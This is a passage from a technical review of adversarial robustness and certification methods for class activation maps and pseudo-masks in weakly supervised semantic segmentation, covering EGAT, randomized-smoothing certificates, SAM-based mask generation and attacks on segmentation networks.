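Bhusal and colleagues also report that adversarial training worsened "output-side stability", the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. On CIFAR-10 the score rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Because adversarial training makes the logits change less, the ratio can rise even when the map also changes less. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the combined method the most comprehensible, 27% chose plain adversarial training and 15% chose standard training.

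EGAT is the method closest to what a CAM-based pipeline needs. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Grad-CAM itself. For each image, EGAT computes a PGD perturbation that raises the classification error, then penalises differences between the clean and perturbed images in class probabilities and Grad-CAM maps. Another loss term pulls the map towards a guide that marks where the classifier should look, and further terms do the same for blends of two images.

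EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the photograph as its guide, so nobody has to draw one. This resembles ART's use of the image as a target. Its weakness is that bright pixels get high target scores whatever they show, so in a photograph of a black dog on snow, the snow would score higher than the dog. Replacing the greyscale guides with human-labelled ones raised accuracy on VOC2007 images from 46.59% to 56.80% for a classifier trained on a different collection.

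The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 classifiers with and without EGAT. The PGD attack has a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

| Images | Clean, standard | Clean, EGAT | Under PGD, standard | Under PGD, EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.68% | 99.66% | 38.51% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 76.17% | 78.74% | 4.24% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 81.25% | 83.61% | 7.04% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 84.88% | 86.66% | 12.96% | 45.18% |

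EGAT did not reduce clean accuracy on any of these collections. On four sets of wildlife camera photographs, the change in clean accuracy ranged from −1.1 to +1.4 points. Training took 16% longer per pass through the data.

The guide did little to make the predictions more robust. Without it, accuracy under attack on VOC2007 was 47.59%, slightly higher than with the full method. The guide did affect the maps. At one wildlife camera, hiding the region they highlighted lowered the true class's probability by 58 points with the guide and 38 without it.

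The researchers did not test EGAT with only the penalty on Grad-CAM changes removed, so the penalty's individual effect is unknown. They show maps before and after an attack for only three photographs. EGAT's maps stayed on the dog in all three, but the attack was designed to change the predicted class, and an attack aimed at the Grad-CAM map might have moved it.

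## Certifying individual pixels of a map

Methods such as ART train for stable maps, but a better attack might still succeed. Only a certificate can rule that out, for every perturbation below a given size. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies single pixels of an attribution map. The procedure only has to run the attribution method on noisy copies of the image, so it works for any attribution method, including CAM and Grad-CAM. However, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations and applies to a modified map instead of the one that users normally see.

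### Turning the map into two classes

Anani and colleagues treat the map as a segmentation with two classes, "important" and "unimportant". They process each image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and compute the attribution map of the noisy image.
2. Mark the top $K$% of pixels in that map as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. Repeat this 100 times with fresh noise.
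4. If a pixel has the same class often enough to show that the probability of that class exceeds a threshold $\tau$, certify the pixel as belonging to it.
5. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the pixel without a class.

In the four-cell dog map (8, 4, 0, 0) with $K$ = 50, each noisy copy marks two of the four cells as important (1). If the cells are marked important in 100, 78, 20 and 2 of 100 copies, and $\tau$ is 0.75, the procedure certifies the first cell as important and the last as unimportant, and abstains on the middle two. The third cell was unimportant in 80 copies, which is more than 75. But a cell whose true probability of being unimportant was exactly 0.75 would reach 80 or more about 15% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to certify the third cell.

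Marking the top $K$% of pixels resembles making a seed, but $K$ fixes the marked area in advance, whereas a seed can be any size because its threshold is a fraction of the map's maximum. With $K$ = 10, a tenth of the picture is marked whether it shows a small bird or a large dog.

### Why noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing replaces a function's output with its most common output under random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later papers build on. They proved it for classifiers, and it also applies to labelling a pixel as important or unimportant.

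Let $p$ be the probability that a pixel comes out as important under noise. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. When $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds contain nearly the same images with nearly the same frequencies, so $p$ can't change abruptly. The worst case is a flat boundary, at right angles to $\delta$, between the images where the pixel is important and those where it isn't. Then $p$ falls to

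$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. "Important" remains the more common class as long as this value is above one half, which means as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every certified pixel has $p > \tau$, so one radius holds for all of them:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

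Anani and colleagues mostly use $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$. Three quarters of the standard normal distribution lies below 0.674, so $R$ = 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for large ones, whereas curvature bounds need constants that are very hard to compute for a deep classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no one can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

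*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extends certification from one output to a whole image. Its proof shows that no perturbation within the radius can switch a certified pixel from important to unimportant or the other way round. This is slightly weaker than the theorem as stated, which says that a certified pixel gets the same result for every perturbed image within the radius. At the edge of the radius, a pixel with $p$ = 0.80 could fall to 0.57, which is still a majority but is below $\tau$, so running the procedure on the perturbed image might produce an abstention.

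### How much evidence a pixel needs

A map of 224 × 224 pixels requires 50,176 separate decisions, enough that some pixels would pass by luck. Fischer and colleagues limit the chance of even one false certification in the image to $\alpha$, which Anani and colleagues set to 0.001. The simplest way is to test each pixel at a level of $\alpha$/50,176, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction, which starts at that level and relaxes it as more pixels pass.

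This makes the test much stricter than $\tau$ suggests. A pixel with a true probability of 0.75 would have the same class in at least 96 of 100 copies with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, just below the starting level. In practice, a pixel therefore needs the same class in about 96 copies, not 76.

The same arithmetic explains why Anani and colleagues could certify nothing with $\tau$ = 0.95. A pixel whose true probability was 0.95 would have the same class in all 100 copies with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. This exceeds 0.001, so even a pixel that never changed class would fail with 100 copies. It would need about 350 to pass.

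The method is practical because it can abstain on individual pixels. If Fischer and colleagues had required a guarantee for the complete segmentation, a single unstable pixel would have prevented it. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they report that their certified network labelled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 11% at a radius of 0.17, while a network trained without noise labelled 97% correctly with no guarantee. On Pascal Context, which has more varied scenes, accuracy was 55% with the certificate and 77% without it.

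### How small a radius of 0.10 is

The size of the radius depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Anani and colleagues don't state. The usual scale runs from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues equate a radius of 1.0 with changing one pixel value by 255 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 values by 8. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which builds on their code, adds the noise before normalising the image, so the radius refers to the original pixels.

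On that scale, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

This is about 120 times $R$. Normalisation divides the pixel values by about 0.23, so if Anani and colleagues added the noise after normalisation instead, the radius of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.02 on the original pixel scale.

Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker who stays within the radius could change about 660 of these values by one step each, less than half a percent of the image. Certifying against the full 8/255 attack at the same $\tau$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 18, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise a dog through that much noise.

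The radius is a lower limit on robustness, so a map may withstand much larger changes, as CAMs partly did when Boopathy and colleagues attacked them at 8/255. But the certificate does not cover perturbations of that size, which most of the attacks on maps described so far use.

Certificates for the predicted class hold at somewhat larger radii than those for maps. Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. For maps, Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which they obtained by adding more noise. They certified fewer pixels for most attribution methods as the radius grew.

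### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed, binarised map, which can differ from the map of the clean photograph. A pixel may be in the top 10% in nearly every noisy copy but not in the clean photograph, or the reverse. An attacker can still distort an ordinary Grad-CAM heat map of the same image, so users benefit from the guarantee only if they look at the certified map. The certified map discards the pixels' scores, but Anani and colleagues recover some of this information by overlaying certified maps for several values of $K$. A pixel certified at $K$ = 5 then appears more important than one certified only at $K$ = 50.

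The map certificate does not cover the predicted class either. A perturbation within the radius could change "dog" to "cat" while every certified pixel kept its label. The joint attacks on class and map are designed to do this, so the certificate would not stop them. A user who needed both guarantees could certify the class separately with the method of Cohen and colleagues.

Other researchers have certified the link between pixels and prediction instead of the map's stability. *FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of input features that is provably sufficient for the prediction, so that small changes to the other features can't overturn it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, by Xue, Alur and Wong, smooths a classifier with respect to masking, which limits how much its output can change when features are hidden or revealed. We learn more from these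 guarantees about what the network needs for its decision than from certifying a top-$K$ pixel, which only shows that the pixel keeps its place in the ranking.

### Earlier certificates for the whole map

Before 2025, most certificates gave a single number for the whole map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, computed a lower limit on the top-$k$ intersection. They add noise, binarise each noisy gradient map and average the results, so a pixel's score $s$ is the share of noisy copies in which it was near the top. They then sort the scores. At least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$ if

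$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge s_{[2k-i]}$$

where $s_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\rho$ is the largest perturbation allowed. The factor of 2 is there because one score may fall while the other rises.

When the condition holds, the first $i$ pixels can't fall below any pixel that previously ranked $2k-i$ or lower. If one of those low-ranked pixels enters the new top $k$, the first $i$ pixels must be there too. If none does, the new top $k$ consists of pixels that previously ranked above $2k-i$. Only $k-i-1$ of these were outside the old top $k$, so at least $i+1$ of the old members remain.

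Binarising was essential, since the guarantees for ordinary averaged gradients were vacuous, partly because of sampling error. Averaging over the usual 50 noisy copies leaves an uncertainty of ±0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues needed 8,192 copies to reduce this to ±0.031. Testing whether a probability exceeds a fixed threshold is easier than estimating it, which helps explain why Anani and colleagues could use only 100 copies.

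Anani and colleagues describe their method as the first to certify individual pixels. Levine and colleagues had already proved a limit on how far a single pixel's rank can fall, but they used it to justify binarising and did not turn it into maps that a person could inspect.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also certifies the top-$k$ intersection. The method combines noisy maps by a vote in which each map's pixels receive points according to their rank. The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, which measures how much a random output can depend on small changes to its input. It covers other distances besides ℓ2, including ℓ∞. In experiments, the maps were about 10% more robust than those of Levine and colleagues.

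A third approach bounds how much two whole maps can differ. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*, derived an upper bound on the change that assumes the network is locally linear. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, dropped that assumption. They average the maps of images drawn uniformly from a ball around the original and give a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps before and after an attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the bounds were between 0.17 and 0.30, so the certificate allows an angle of up to 72 to 80 degrees between the two maps. Each image took about 15 seconds.

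Even those limits may be too high. The formula gives the similarity after a change at right angles to the original map, but a change that also points partly in the opposite direction can reduce it further. For a map of length 1 and a change of length 0.8, the formula gives 0.78, but the similarity can fall to 0.60. However, none of the 200,000 MNIST images attacked in each setting fell below its limit.

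Anani and colleagues object that a single number doesn't show where a map is unstable, and that a few unstable pixels can ruin it. This matters particularly for segmentation labels. If 80% of the top pixels are guaranteed to stay in the top set, the label's quality still depends on whether the other 20% are scattered along a dog's outline or make up its whole head.

### Twelve attribution methods compared

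Anani and colleagues certified maps for 100 ImageNet validation images that two of the classifiers had recognised with high confidence. They used five classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The 12 attribution methods fall into three families:

- Five methods pass information backwards through the network: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and LRP.
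- Five weight feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two alter the image and watch the output. Occlusion slides a box over it, while RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages them according to the class score.

They computed each map at the input, with a score for every pixel, and again at the last layer with a spatial grid, enlarging the result to the image size. They left out LRP and CAM for the transformer.

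The first measure is the percentage of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. The second, certified localization, uses a 2 × 2 grid of photographs from four different classes. Anani and colleagues compute the map for one class and measure the share of pixels certified as important that lie in that class's photograph. A random map would score 25%.

The main results for convolutional networks at a radius of 0.10 were as follows.

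| Method | Layer | Pixels certified | Certified localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Input | More than any other method | Nearly perfect at $K$ = 10 |
| LRP | Input | Second only to RISE | Nearly perfect at $K$ = 10 |
| Plain gradient | Input | Almost none | High, but based on few pixels |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Final | Many | Nearly perfect at $K$ = 10 |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Final | More than any other method | About the same as chance |

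Anani and colleagues conclude that RISE and LRP strike the best balance, also taking into account how much the classifier's confidence drops when the certified pixels are deleted. RISE also did well on the transformer. Its random masks probably help, since it already averages over many altered images before the certification adds noise. But with 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies, RISE needs 600,000 passes through the network to certify one image, whereas CAM needs about 100.

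CAM and Grad-CAM had the best certified localization at the final layer. Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM certified more pixels, but their localization fell below chance at larger radii. All the methods that weight feature maps certified far fewer pixels on the transformer, possibly because its last layer lacks the spatial structure of convolutional features. Results for ResNets may therefore not apply to segmentation pipelines that take their maps from transformers.

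Part of the improvement in localization scores at small $K$ comes from the test itself. At $K$ = 50, the "important" pixels fill half the grid but the right photograph fills only a quarter, so a map with every pixel certified could score no more than 50%. At $K$ = 10, all the important pixels can fit inside the right photograph. The test also measures only whether the map picks the right photograph. It doesn't compare the certified region with an object's outline, and Anani and colleagues did not train a segmentation network on their maps.

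A certified CAM also has less detail than the term "pixel-level" suggests. For a 224 × 224 image, a ResNet's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, so all 50,176 pixel labels come from 49 scores. Neighbouring pixels therefore mostly keep or lose their certificates together. LRP at the input shows finer detail, such as a fish's eye at $K$ = 5.

### A stable map with no information in it

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that a robust map can be useless. At the final layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced almost the same pattern for every image, so the certification rate was very high but the localization was no better than guessing.

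Anani and colleagues attribute the pattern to max-pooling, but in a ResNet, global average pooling is enough to cause it. It makes the logit's derivative equal to $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of feature map $k$, whatever the image, so every cell gets the same score. Neither noise nor an attacker can change that without changing the weights. On some of the photograph grids, the procedure certified every pixel as unimportant, because no cell stood out from the others. In such a network, Grad-CAM gets all its information about location from the feature maps it multiplies by these derivatives.

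A falsified map could be certified for the same reason. Noisy copies of a photograph should all produce the smiley face that Viering and colleagues built into VGG-16, so the procedure would certify most of the face's pixels, even though the face has nothing to do with the prediction. The guarantee limits how much changes to the image can alter the map, but doesn't cover changes to the network.

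## How errors in the map reach the segmentation mask

A certificate limits how much an attack can change parts of a map, but the segmentation network learns from the pseudo-mask made from that map. Thresholding, refinement and training can each remove an error in the map or make it worse.

### The threshold

In the four-cell dog map (8, 4, 0, 0), a threshold at 20% of the maximum gives a two-cell seed that matches the dog. If an attack changes the map to (4, 8, 0, 0), the highest score moves to a different cell, but the seed stays the same because no cell has crossed the threshold. Top-k intersection and rank correlation can therefore overstate the damage to a seed.

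The threshold can also magnify an error, because it depends on the map's maximum. If the attack leaves the dog's two cells unchanged and raises the last cell to 45, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 9. Both dog cells fall below it, so the seed contains only one grass cell and the IoU drops from 1 to 0.

Pipelines normally use one threshold for the whole dataset, which causes errors even without an attack. In *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, Lee, Kim and Shim (2022) used human-drawn masks to find the best threshold for each VOC training image. The best threshold varied widely, even among photographs of dogs. With a single threshold of 0.15, some seeds covered only part of the animal and others extended far into the background.

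To fix this, they train a second network, AMN, whose maps are close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, so that most thresholds give nearly the same mask. Its training labels are ordinary CAM seeds refined with a conditional random field (CRF). AMN can also restrict each pixel to background and the classes on the image's label list. The table gives the mIoU of the resulting pseudo-masks on VOC training images.

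| Maps from | Refined with CRF | Refined with IRN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| AMN without the class restriction | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| AMN | 65.3 | 72.2 |

In images with several classes, an error in one class's map can also damage another class's mask. *Pseudo Mask Matters in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) points out that pipelines give each pixel to the class with the highest score, although the classifier never learned to choose between classes competing for the same pixel. If the cat map wrongly scores higher than the dog map on part of the dog, those pixels are labelled "cat", which lowers the IoU of both classes.

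### Refinement

Refinement works well when a seed is in the right place but incomplete, which is probably why refining with IRN roughly halved AdvCAM's lead over plain CAM.

The same process can make a misplaced seed worse. If the seed is on the grass, the label may spread to similar pixels until it covers the whole lawn, stopping at the dog's outline. The result would have cleaner edges than the seed and might look more trustworthy.

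Refinement also can't detect that a classifier has learned to associate an object with its surroundings. Lee, Kim and Shim report that AMN still confuses trains with railway tracks and boats with water. These errors come from the original CAMs, and the second network doesn't remove them. The class restriction doesn't either, because "boat" is on the image's list of classes.

### Nine explanation methods on one classifier

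The choice of explanation method also affects the seed. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied nine methods to the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without training it further. They thresholded the maps and measured their overlap with object masks on VOC, the CUB bird photographs and USIS10K, a set of underwater scenes.

Four of the methods are new here. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when the image shows mainly the region that map highlights. FasterScore-CAM saves time by skipping less important feature maps. VarGrad measures how much the pixel gradients vary between noisy copies of the image. KernelSHAP hides many combinations of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and estimates how much each patch contributes. The last row is a weighted combination of several maps.

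| Method | VOC | Birds | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Score-CAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| FasterScore-CAM | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| VarGrad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Fused map | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

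On VOC, the choice of attribution method alone changes the overlap by up to 31 points. The ranking of methods also depends on the images. Occlusion is one of the weaker methods on VOC but second best on underwater scenes.

The paper's text doesn't always match these numbers:

- It says that Score-CAM achieves only 0.4 to 0.6, but the table has 0.65 on VOC.
- It describes FasterScore-CAM and VarGrad as modest improvements. VarGrad is worse than Score-CAM on all three datasets, and FasterScore-CAM is better only on underwater scenes, by 0.02.
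- It names Score-CAM or a tuned Grad-CAM as the best single method, but Grad-CAM++ has the highest overlap of any single method on every dataset.
- It says that Grad-CAM covers only 50–60% of the object on VOC. A region's IoU with an object can't exceed the share of the object that it covers, so an IoU of 0.70 would require coverage of at least 70%.

The last mismatch may come from how the scores were measured. Somani and Prasad measured coverage against masks from SAM2, a later version of SAM, but overlap against human-drawn masks, and the thresholds may have differed. The overlap scores may also include the background class, which would raise them. For comparison, plain CAM seeds scored 48.8% on VOC in the AdvCAM experiments. The table is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the quality of a typical seed.

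### When two methods disagree

Somani and Prasad also compared the maps with each other. On VOC, the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and they report similarly low overlap for other pairs. They don't conclude that the maps are wrong, since different methods can give different but valid views of the same decision.

Two maps can have an IoU of only 0.4 even when both stay entirely on the object. Suppose Grad-CAM's region covers 70% of the object and LIME's covers 46%, as in the table for VOC, and neither spills into the background. If the two methods picked their parts of the object independently, the regions would share 0.70 × 0.46 = 32% of it and together cover 84%, giving an IoU of 0.32/0.84, or 0.38. In practice, Somani and Prasad found that LIME's regions often did spill into the background.

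This makes disagreement hard to use as a warning of an attack. Agreement doesn't prove that a seed is good either. If the classifier relies on railway tracks to recognise trains, several accurate maps may all highlight the tracks.

Somani and Prasad combine maps by agreement, giving more weight in each image to maps that overlap with the running combination, have low entropy and don't diverge much from the others. This raised the overlap on VOC from 0.71 for the best single method to 0.78. On underwater scenes, however, the fused map scored only 0.55, compared with 0.74 for Grad-CAM++.

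Fusion that gives more weight to maps that agree can suppress the only correct map. The paper fuses maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Score-CAM for segmentation. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both weight the network's feature maps, so an attack that distorts the feature maps could give them the same error. The fusion would then favour that error, even if the integrated gradients map were correct.

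### Letting SAM2 draw the mask

SAM and its successors can turn a few points on an object into a complete outline. In 2023, the year SAM came out, *Segment Anything is A Good Pseudo-label Generator for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* proposed using it to make pseudo-masks. Somani and Prasad do something similar with SAM2. They give it foreground points from the high end of the fused map and background points from the lowest 10%, and it returns a mask. They train neither the classifier nor SAM2 for the task.

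The masks reached 78.4% mIoU on VOC, one point below the 79.4% that the paper lists for a DeepLabV3+ trained on human-drawn masks. The paper also says that the method surpasses recent SAM-based pipelines, but its comparison includes one that uses a larger network and reaches 81.6%.

It is unclear how much of the 78.4% comes from the maps. Somani and Prasad write that SAM2 improved the results dramatically and that success depended on its ability to correct the maps. But in their table, which is described as comparing maps with masks, the fused map already has an overlap of 0.78 on VOC. Either SAM2 added almost nothing, or the 0.78 already includes its effect, or the two numbers use different measures. They also report that the fused map beat the best single map by at least five points when used as a prompt, so the prompt does matter.

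Prompting SAM2 requires much less from a map than building a seed does. On underwater scenes, KernelSHAP had an overlap of only 0.29 but a localisation accuracy of 0.90, which roughly means its highest score was on the object in nine images out of ten. SAM2 may be able to outline a whole fish from a single point on it.

This ability comes from a segmentation prior that SAM2 learned from masks. Somani and Prasad acknowledge that using this prior breaks the strict rules of WSSS, and they call their approach "FM-assisted weak supervision", where FM stands for foundation model.

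SAM2 would probably correct a map that covers only a truck's cab. But if an attack moved the high scores from the truck to a cloud, as in the example from Ghorbani and colleagues, the points would be on the cloud and SAM2 might outline that instead. The pipeline would then label the cloud "truck", and the error wouldn't be visible in the mask's sharp edge. Comparing the map with the SAM2 mask wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would mark the cloud.

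Somani and Prasad don't train a segmentation network on these masks. Better seeds usually lead to better networks, but later steps can add information that the map lacks. IRN turned seeds scoring 48.8% into pseudo-masks scoring 66.3%, so Somani and Prasad's argument that a seed sets a ceiling on the final result can't be literally true.

### Training on wrong labels

The segmentation network learns from thousands of pseudo-masks, so errors that differ from image to image can partly cancel. Suppose dogs' legs look much the same throughout the training set, and the pseudo-masks label 30% of leg pixels as background. To minimise cross-entropy, the network should give "dog" a probability of 0.7 on every leg, and it then labels all legs correctly. If the pseudo-masks label 60% of leg pixels as background, the network should give "dog" a probability of only 0.4. It then labels every leg as background,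 so training increases the error from 60% to 100%.

Real legs vary and networks don't reach this optimum, but two results suggest that training does correct errors. AMN learned from pseudo-masks that scored 54.3%, and its own masks for the same images scored 62.1% without the class restriction. In the AdvCAM experiments, pseudo-masks from plain CAMs fell 33.7 points short of perfect, but the DeepLab network trained on them scored only 13.3 points lower than one trained on human-drawn masks.

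Errors that are consistent across pseudo-masks don't cancel out when the segmentation network trains on them. Somani and Prasad give the example of a classifier that uses water to recognise boats. If most pseudo-masks for "boat" include water, the segmentation network learns to label water as "boat". An attacker would therefore do more harm by moving every boat map onto the water than by moving each map to a random place.

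### Giving uncertain labels less weight

Chang and colleagues try to stop the network from treating all pseudo-labels as equally reliable. Their system, UGRL, trains the classifier and the segmentation network together and estimates how reliable each class label is in each image.

1. For each class in an image, UGRL computes a vector $H_c$ that represents how the class appears there.
2. It keeps a running average of these vectors over the training images, the prototype $P_c$.
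3. The uncertainty of the class in that image is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$u_c = 1 - \frac{H_c\cdot P_c}{\|H_c\|\,\|P_c\|}$$

4. Each pixel takes the uncertainty of the class that its pseudo-label names. Classes and pixels with lower uncertainty count for more in training.
5. The 35% of pixels with the lowest uncertainty take part in an additional contrastive loss. It makes the network's internal features more similar for pixels with the same label and less similar for pixels with different labels.

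A sofa that looks unlike most other sofas therefore has less influence on training. But UGRL assigns the same uncertainty to every pixel labelled "sofa" in that image, whether the pixel shows the sofa or the carpet next to it. This weighting can reduce the influence of a whole class in one image, but it can't single out the wrong part of a pseudo-mask.

The published formula for $H_c$ also seems incomplete. It multiplies one pooled score for the class by a fixed row of a projection matrix. Two positive multiples of the same vector have a cosine of 1, so the uncertainty would be close to zero for nearly every image. The working system presumably pools richer features.

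The table shows the effect of adding the parts of UGRL, in mIoU on the VOC validation set.

| Version | CAM pseudo-labels | Segmentation network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Uncertainty in the classification loss | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Uncertainty in both losses | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Contrastive loss on unfiltered pseudo-labels | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Full UGRL | 77.9 | 77.4 |

The segmentation network improved by 14 points and the maps by 12.6. Most of the network's gain therefore came with better pseudo-labels, and only a little from narrowing the gap between the labels and the network from 1.9 points to 0.5. Because the segmentation network shares a backbone with the part that produces the maps, improving one can also improve the other.

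Filtering clearly affects how well the contrastive loss works. Using 5% of pixels gave 75.8%, 35% gave 77.4%, and 80% gave 74.2%. On COCO, 80% also did worse than 5%. Beyond a certain point, adding labels makes the results worse because too many of them are wrong.

Chang and colleagues report relative improvements over the best earlier methods of 2.5% on VOC validation, 1.6% on VOC test and 2.1% on COCO. Their mIoU scores are 77.4%, 77.1% and 48.2%, which are gains of 1.9, 1.2 and 1.0 points.

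These tests use the ordinary errors of CAMs, not errors caused by an attack. An attacker who moved all boat maps onto the water would also move the prototype for "boat", so the wrong labels might look typical.

### Attacks on the segmentation network

Even when the pseudo-mask is correct, an attacker can perturb the images that users later submit to the finished network. Segmentation networks get some natural protection from using context. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network can use a rider to recognise the motorcycle underneath, even after an attack on the motorcycle. But the same reliance on context also lets a network wrongly learn that water is part of a boat.

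*SegTrans* weakens this protection by computing the perturbation from many copies of the image, each showing only randomly chosen rectangles. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network, and it also fools other segmentation networks, so the attacker doesn't need a copy of the target network. The average success rate rose by 8.55% over earlier methods.

EroSeg, which Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, starts with the weakest pixels and works outwards. It first attacks correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, which tend to be near edges or on small objects. At step $t$, the limit rises to

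$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

This is 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two, so the attack soon includes pixels the network was nearly certain about. By then, the labels around them may already be wrong, and context no longer helps. Pixels on objects get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps reduced mIoU on VOC to below 3%.

EroSeg is mainly meant to produce examples for adversarial training. The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on VOC. The number after each method is the number of attack steps per training image.

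| Training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.23 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| PGD, 3 | 71.81 | 32.96 | 21.05 |
| EroSeg, 3 | 73.53 | 34.58 | 21.62 |
| PGD, 7 | 65.84 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| RP-PGD, 7 | 69.28 | 39.06 | 26.01 |
| EroSeg, 7 | 71.49 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

EroSeg's advantage over RP-PGD, an earlier attack designed for segmentation, is 2.2 points on clean images but less than one point under attack. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but 20 steps of PGD still remove more than 60% of the best network's clean score. The robust scores may be too high because the comparison doesn't include EroSeg itself as a test attack, and EroSeg was stronger than PGD on ordinary networks.

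The lower clean scores fit a warning in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) about training only on adversarial images.

All of these networks learned from human-drawn masks. Adversarial training on pseudo-masks can also reinforce labelling errors. If a pseudo-mask labels a patch of water "boat", PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the network predict another class, possibly "background", which is correct. Training then teaches the network to keep predicting "boat" despite the perturbation. No results yet show how much this matters.

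### One perturbation against SAM3

Pipelines that use SAM3 also inherit its weaknesses. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation that they could add to any image. SAM3 first estimates whether the named object is present and where, then draws its mask. The attack, AdvPCS, pushes these estimates towards a probability of 1%, so that SAM3 draws no mask. To make the perturbation work for many prompts, the attack trains it on the prompts that give the object the highest score, since these are the hardest to defeat.

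With text prompts and a budget of 10/255, the average mIoU on images from the SA-CO dataset fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. This is an average over three models:

| Model | Clean images | With the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 87.54 | 0.07 |
| SAM3.1 | 72.65 | 0.61 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 75.06 | 11.19 |

Prompting with a box around the object gave more protection than prompting with text. On images from YouTube videos, the average score with box prompts fell from 82.24% to 25.41%, while EfficientSAM3's score fell only from 71.04% to 59.43%. The attack may not carry over to SAM or SAM2, according to the paper, so these results don't show that the SAM2 masks of Somani and Prasad are equally fragile. The results are more relevant to TAG, which builds on SAM3.

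If someone used AdvPCS to spoil pseudo-masks, the attack would be fairly easy to notice, because the image labels would include an object that SAM3 had missed.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

No published study appears to have perturbed or poisoned WSSS training images to corrupt the pseudo-masks and then measured the performance of a segmentation network trained on those masks. Related work makes such an attack plausible, but how much damage it would do is unknown.

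In ordinary segmentation, an attacker has to edit the pixel labels to make them wrong. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes backdoor attacks that add a trigger to some training images and change the labels of selected pixels, so that the trigger later causes the same error. In WSSS, the pipeline generates the pixel labels, so an attacker might corrupt them by changing only the images. Anyone who checked the image-level labels would find them correct.

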